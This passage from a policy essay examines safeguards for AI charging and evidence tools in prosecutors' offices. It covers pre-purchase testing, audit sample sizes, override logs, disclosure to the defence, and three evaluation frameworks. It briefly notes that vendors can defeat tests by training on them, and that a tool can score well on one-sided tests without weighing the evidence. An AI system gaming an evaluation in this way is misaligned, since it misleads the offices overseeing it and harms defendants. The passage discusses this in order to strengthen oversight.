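An office can find some of a program's faults before buying it by testing it on cases in which people should not be charged. PDP-Bench uses real decisions not to prosecute, while Pulvino and colleagues planted legal flaws in police reports. Both tests revealed weaknesses that did not show up in ordinary accuracy scores, so this safeguard is better supported by evidence than most. But testing only detects faults, and someone still has to fix the program or refuse to buy it.

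A good test would use two versions of each case. In one version of the bag case, the file would contain a shift roster showing that the man was due at work. In the other, his employer would say that he had the night off. A program that proposes robbery in both versions is not taking the roster into account. A program that rejects robbery in both may tend to reject charges whatever the evidence, but it would still do very well on a test that used only the first version.

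Vendors can defeat a test by training their software on it, so an office would need to keep its test cases private, replace some of them regularly, and repeat the test after every update. Planted flaws are also likely to be more clear-cut than real ones, so a pass is weaker evidence of how the software handles real cases than a failure is.

### How many files an audit has to cover

Testing before purchase cannot show how a tool performs on next year's files, so an office also needs to check a random sample of finished work. Suppose an evidence tool misses something important in 1% of cases. The chance that one randomly chosen case is free of such a miss is 0.99. For n cases, the chance of finding at least one miss is:

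P = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If the true miss rate is 1%, an auditor who checks 100 cases has only a 63% chance of finding at least one miss. With 300 cases, the chance is 95%. If the auditor checks 300 cases and finds no misses, the office can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is no higher than about 1%, but it cannot conclude that the rate is zero. An office that handles 10,000 cases a year could still have up to about 100 misses.

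The sample has to come from all cases, not just those that drew complaints, and the auditor has to read the original material. If that takes four hours per file, 300 files require 1,200 hours, more than half a year's work for one person. If auditors notice only 80% of the tool's misses, the office needs about 373 files for the same 95% chance.

Planting evidence can reduce the work of the audit. Suppose one case in ten contains important exculpatory evidence and the tool misses it in a tenth of those, which gives the same overall rate of 1%. Only about 30 files in a random sample of 300 would contain such evidence, and reviewers would have to read all 300 to find them. If the office instead adds such evidence to copies of 29 old files, it has the same 95% chance of catching a miss, provided the planted evidence is as hard to find as real evidence.

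An audit mainly estimates how often a tool fails. If a tool had 100 misses among an office's 10,000 cases, a sample of 300 cases would be expected to include three of them, and the other 97 people would not know that the tool had failed them. To find them, the office would have to search again through the rest of the files the tool had processed, starting with those of people in prison.

### Logs, and telling the defence

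When an audit finds a mistake, a log can show how it happened. A useful log for a charging program would contain the program's version, input text and full output, and the times at which the prosecutor opened the output and recorded a charge. If the prosecutor in the bag case had written "forcible seizure" at 10:05, opened the program's proposal at 10:06 and changed the charge to robbery at 10:07, the defence would have good reason to question the change. But a log can't show whether someone who had a file open for an hour read it.

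*Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), a framework from the Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation, calls for a record of every override and the reasons for it. These records would help an office find faults in a program, but asking for reasons only from people who disagree with the program would again make it easier to agree.

The defence can use a log only if it knows that one exists. The Council on Criminal Justice recommends that people be able to get meaningful information about how AI was used in their case and challenge decisions that it influenced. The EU will provide a similar right to an explanation for high-risk systems, but that right may not cover a prosecutor's charging program.

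In California's race-blind charging reviews, prosecutors must record and explain any change between their first and second decisions. They must disclose this on request, but only after sentencing or the dismissal of all charges. A defendant deciding whether to plead guilty therefore has no right under this law to learn that the prosecutor first decided not to charge. An office that used charging software could avoid this problem by giving the defence the log with the plea offer.

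Public registers are a weaker form of disclosure because they describe a tool in general, not its effect on a particular case. Britain made such records compulsory for central government, but Adams Bhatti found only 23 completed ones in early 2025. The same report describes the sub-postmasters, who ran local post offices and whom the Post Office prosecuted on the basis of computer records. Many knew that the case against them rested on a computer system, but they could not overcome the legal presumption that it was reliable, and courts wrongly convicted them. Telling defence lawyers about a charging program would similarly achieve little if they could not test it or pay an expert to do so.

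### Three frameworks for choosing tools

Several organisations have tried to combine safeguards like these into a procedure. The JUSTICE report applies to every part of the justice system, while the Council on Criminal Justice wrote its framework for American criminal justice agencies and the communities they affect. In June 2026, The New Atlantis published proposals specifically for prosecutors.

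| | Adams Bhatti, for JUSTICE | Council on Criminal Justice | The New Atlantis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the tool improve access to justice, fair decisions or openness to scrutiny? | Do the benefits justify the risks? | Does the tool follow rules that the office has approved? |
| View of charging | A wrongful charge is a harm that nobody can undo | Any tool that influences charging is a substantial risk | Software may flag departures from policy, but prosecutors decide |
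| When to hold back | Serious risks to rights remain | A trial run reveals harm that the agency cannot prevent | The office has not yet written down its charging rules |

JUSTICE's framework is the simplest. JUSTICE asks developers and users to start from a real problem, and to pause or stop if they cannot control the risks. The framework ends with 12 questions, and the last is whether another approach, including doing nothing, would be better. That is a good question for an office whose real problem is a shortage of staff. However, the framework sets no threshold for unacceptable risk, so an office can buy a tool whatever its answers are.

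The Council on Criminal Justice recommends that agencies first screen out prohibited uses, such as software that makes decisions about liberty with no possibility of substantial human review. Agencies then rate the remaining tools for risk and benefit. Tools with substantial risks need validation by experts who work for neither the vendor nor the agency, along with a trial run, detailed logs and a full reassessment every year. Agencies should generally avoid these tools if their benefits are low. Because the benefit rating depends on evidence from pilots or independent research, a program that recommends charges would probably be among the tools to avoid today.

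A footage search tool would also count as a substantial risk, because it handles sensitive personal data and can influence a charge. That is sensible, since such a tool can miss exculpatory evidence, but the risk rating alone then does not separate tools that surface evidence from systems that reach judgements. They would have to be distinguished by their benefits rating and by how well a lawyer can check their output.

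The council released the framework in March 2026 and three case studies in September. Roberts (2026), in *Critical Case Studies*, says they cover police report-writing tools, public defenders' use of general AI tools, and software that classifies prisoners. None covers a prosecutor's choice of charge. The studies use hypothetical situations, so they show how an agency might reason through the framework, but they don't test whether agencies that follow it make fewer mistakes.

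The New Atlantis proposes four conditions for AI in prosecutors' offices. Officials must approve the legal definitions and rules the AI applies, the same facts must always give the same result, prosecutors must be able to reconstruct how the AI reached that result, and the office must update the rules as it learns from cases. The second condition matters because two chatbots given the same news report may recommend different charges. But a program could meet that condition and still be inaccurate, for example by treating every baton as a weapon.

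The article proposes that AI compare cases with the office's approved policy and flag departures, which a prosecutor would then have to justify or correct. This resembles the Chinese warning systems, but the office would have to write its policy down first. In the bag case, it would have to decide in advance whether an object carried for work counts as a weapon. A new prosecutor could then apply the rule without software, and the man's lawyer could read it and argue that it was wrong.
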